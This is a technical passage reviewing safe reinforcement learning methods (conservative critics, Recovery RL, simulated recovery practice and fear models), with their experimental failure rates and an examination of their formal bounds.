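The conservative critic starts with only a yes-or-no failure signal. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent must fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid. They tested it in five simulations, including a car that had to avoid traps and a four-legged robot learning to walk. The critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. When they varied the permitted failure rate, the average rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes, but even agents with a limit of zero failed quite often before then.

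In the car task, the agent failed less often when the experimenters first gave it 1,000 records marked as safe or unsafe. The car died only after 25 steps in traps, and in the main experiments it received a signal only when it died. The experimenters also tried giving a signal at each step in a trap, so that the network could learn from damage that the car survived.

Recovery RL moves many of the failures to an earlier stage, because it needs records that include failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues caused these failures on purpose, for example by steering the agent from many starting points towards the nearest obstacle. For the block task they used 20,000 recorded steps. The method still worked well with 1,000, but its performance fell sharply with fewer. It did much worse without any training on such records. Its performance dropped much less when it stopped updating its detector and recovery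 policy during exploration.

The records don't have to show how to complete the task. A person can supervise their collection, so the failures can be more controlled than those of an untrained agent. But somebody still has to cause the failures, which is acceptable if a block topples but not if someone is injured.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulations and on a physical surgical robot, whose arm had to reach a target without touching red obstacles. They measured performance by the ratio of successes to failures, after adding 1 to both. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method in simulation and three times as well on the robot. Because the ratio also depends on successes, an agent with more failures can score higher. For example, an agent with 900 successes and 30 failures scores 29, while one with 300 successes and 10 failures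 scores 27. Judged by failures alone, Recovery RL was still among the safest methods in every simulation.

### Learning to recover in simulation first

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) let all the early failures happen in a simulator. A safety policy first practises returning to a stable condition from many kinds of starting states, and the simulator resets after every mistake. This policy is then frozen and kept as a backup while a second policy learns to reach goals. The approach relies on the system responding the same way everywhere. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues compare the agent to a hiker, who can cross unknown terrain because they already know how not to fall.

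The experiments used two unstable systems: a pole balancing on a cart and a drone with four rotors. Doing nothing leads to failure in both, so neither agent can stay safe by stopping when it is unsure.

The program decides when to switch by estimating how long the safety policy would need to reach a stable condition. During practice, the safety policy receives a reward of 1 at every step in that condition and 0 otherwise. If it needs T steps to get there and then stays, its discounted return is γ^T/(1 − γ), so the program can calculate T from the estimated return. With γ = 0.99, a return of 50 corresponds to about 69 steps. To be cautious, the program uses the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes.

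For the cart, the safety policy takes over when this recovery time exceeds 70 steps. It hands back control when the explorer's next action would leave a recovery time below 30 steps.

Time alone isn't a reliable guide, because a network tends to give similar values to neighbouring states even when one can recover and the other can't. The program therefore also uses a function h that rises from −1 in the middle of the permitted range to 0 at its limits. A second network predicts the highest value that h will reach if the safety policy takes over. Its training target is

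(1 − γ)h(s′) + γ · max(h(s′), R(s′, a′)),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action and R is the network's own estimate for them. The maximum ensures that a long safe stretch can't cancel out one dangerous moment, as it could in a sum. The safety policy also takes over if the predicted maximum exceeds −0.1.

Practice took 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone. These are the results of the exploration that followed, with the best settings for each system:

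| | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration steps per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Most mistakes in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Fewest mistakes in any run | 0 | 0 |

The agents made all these mistakes while they were still learning, and the table leaves out those made during practice. An ordinary goal-seeking agent made far more mistakes. It reached about 98% of its goals with the cart, compared with 70% for the safe explorer, but the two did almost equally well with the drone. The safe cart kept away from goals near the ends of its track, which extends 2.4 metres in each direction. The goals extend up to 2.16 metres, where h reaches −0.1.

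Seven mistakes in a million steps is a low rate, but that run would have destroyed seven drones if every mistake had been fatal. The runs without mistakes aren't strong evidence of safety either. With a stricter setting, in which the safety policy took over at 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any of 12 runs but reached few of its goals. Even if those runs were independent, the result would be consistent with up to a 22% chance of at least one mistake per run, at 95% confidence. However, each group of three runs shared a safety policy, and treating the four policies as the independent trials raises the figure to 53%.

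The number of mistakes varied widely with the choice of safety policy. One of the four policies led to none in its three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. The best switching rule also differed between the systems. Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back control gave the best balance for the cart but made the drone less safe. A designer would have to find such differences in simulation, since doing so on the real system would mean crashing it.

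The method also assumes that the agent perceives more than a warning signal provides. The agent knows its position, speed and tilt, and h gives its closeness to failure at every moment. This assumption is reasonable for a limit on tilt, which the robot can measure, but not for a hole that nobody has mapped. The second phase was also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the safety policy would work on a real drone that responds differently from the simulated one.

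### What the formal bounds assume

Neither Recovery RL nor the method with simulated practice has a guarantee for these experiments. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce reward, but not on the number of catastrophes. If the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, a penalty with weight λ lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, that is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the weight of 40 that they used on the hill, the limit would be 0.4.

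Bharadhwaj and colleagues do give a bound on the probability of failure. After each update of the policy, with high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error in measuring the recent failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the network overestimates the relative risk of the policy's actions. The constant δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C is the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to the risk in any state.

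In their experiments, γ was 0.99 and δ was 0.01. The only general limit they give for ε_C is 2, which makes the last term about 2,800. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is useless unless Δ/(1 − γ) cancels that term, which would take a Δ of about 28. But the program caps its risk estimates at 1, so Δ, the overestimate of relative risk, can't exceed 2.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that the total number of failures grows only as the square root of the number of steps if the permitted failure rate shrinks over time. The proof leaves out the last two terms of the bound, and this omission is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel the effect of the policy change. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the network's estimates are poor. The lower failure rates in their simulations are therefore better evidence for the method than the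 bound is.

### When the alarm comes too late

A learned detector can recognise danger and still fail to prevent an accident. In most of the Recovery RL tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a failure happened. The same was true of every mistake that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues examined for the cart with separate thresholds. The program had detected the danger but switched to its safety policy too late to recover.

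Lipton and colleagues saw a related problem with their cart and pole. They first trained the fear model to recognise only the last few steps before a catastrophe. In the bad runs, it warned during exactly the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. They then extended the warning period to 20 steps. Like a sensing range, this period must be at least as long as a recovery takes.

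Disagreement between networks can also be a sign of trouble. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained several networks to make the same prediction, and in a typical failed run the networks disagreed strongly before the mistake. This suggests that the safety policy had too little training in those states. The researchers propose two uses for the disagreement as future work: switching earlier when it is high, and choosing what to train on.

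Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor when the detector raises an alarm but the recovery policy is unreliable. This helps only if the alarm comes early enough for the supervisor to respond.

A detector that uses only the current image must give the same risk estimate to any two states that produce the same image. In the surgical robot test, the danger was visible because an overhead camera showed the obstacles. But at the fork, where going left is fatal in state L and going right is fatal in state R, the two states look the same. Suppose 99% of the training examples came from L. The detector would learn that going right carries a 1% risk, and a threshold of 5% would allow it. If the agent then explores a region where R is as common as L, going right kills it half the time, but the estimate stays at 1% until failures correct it.
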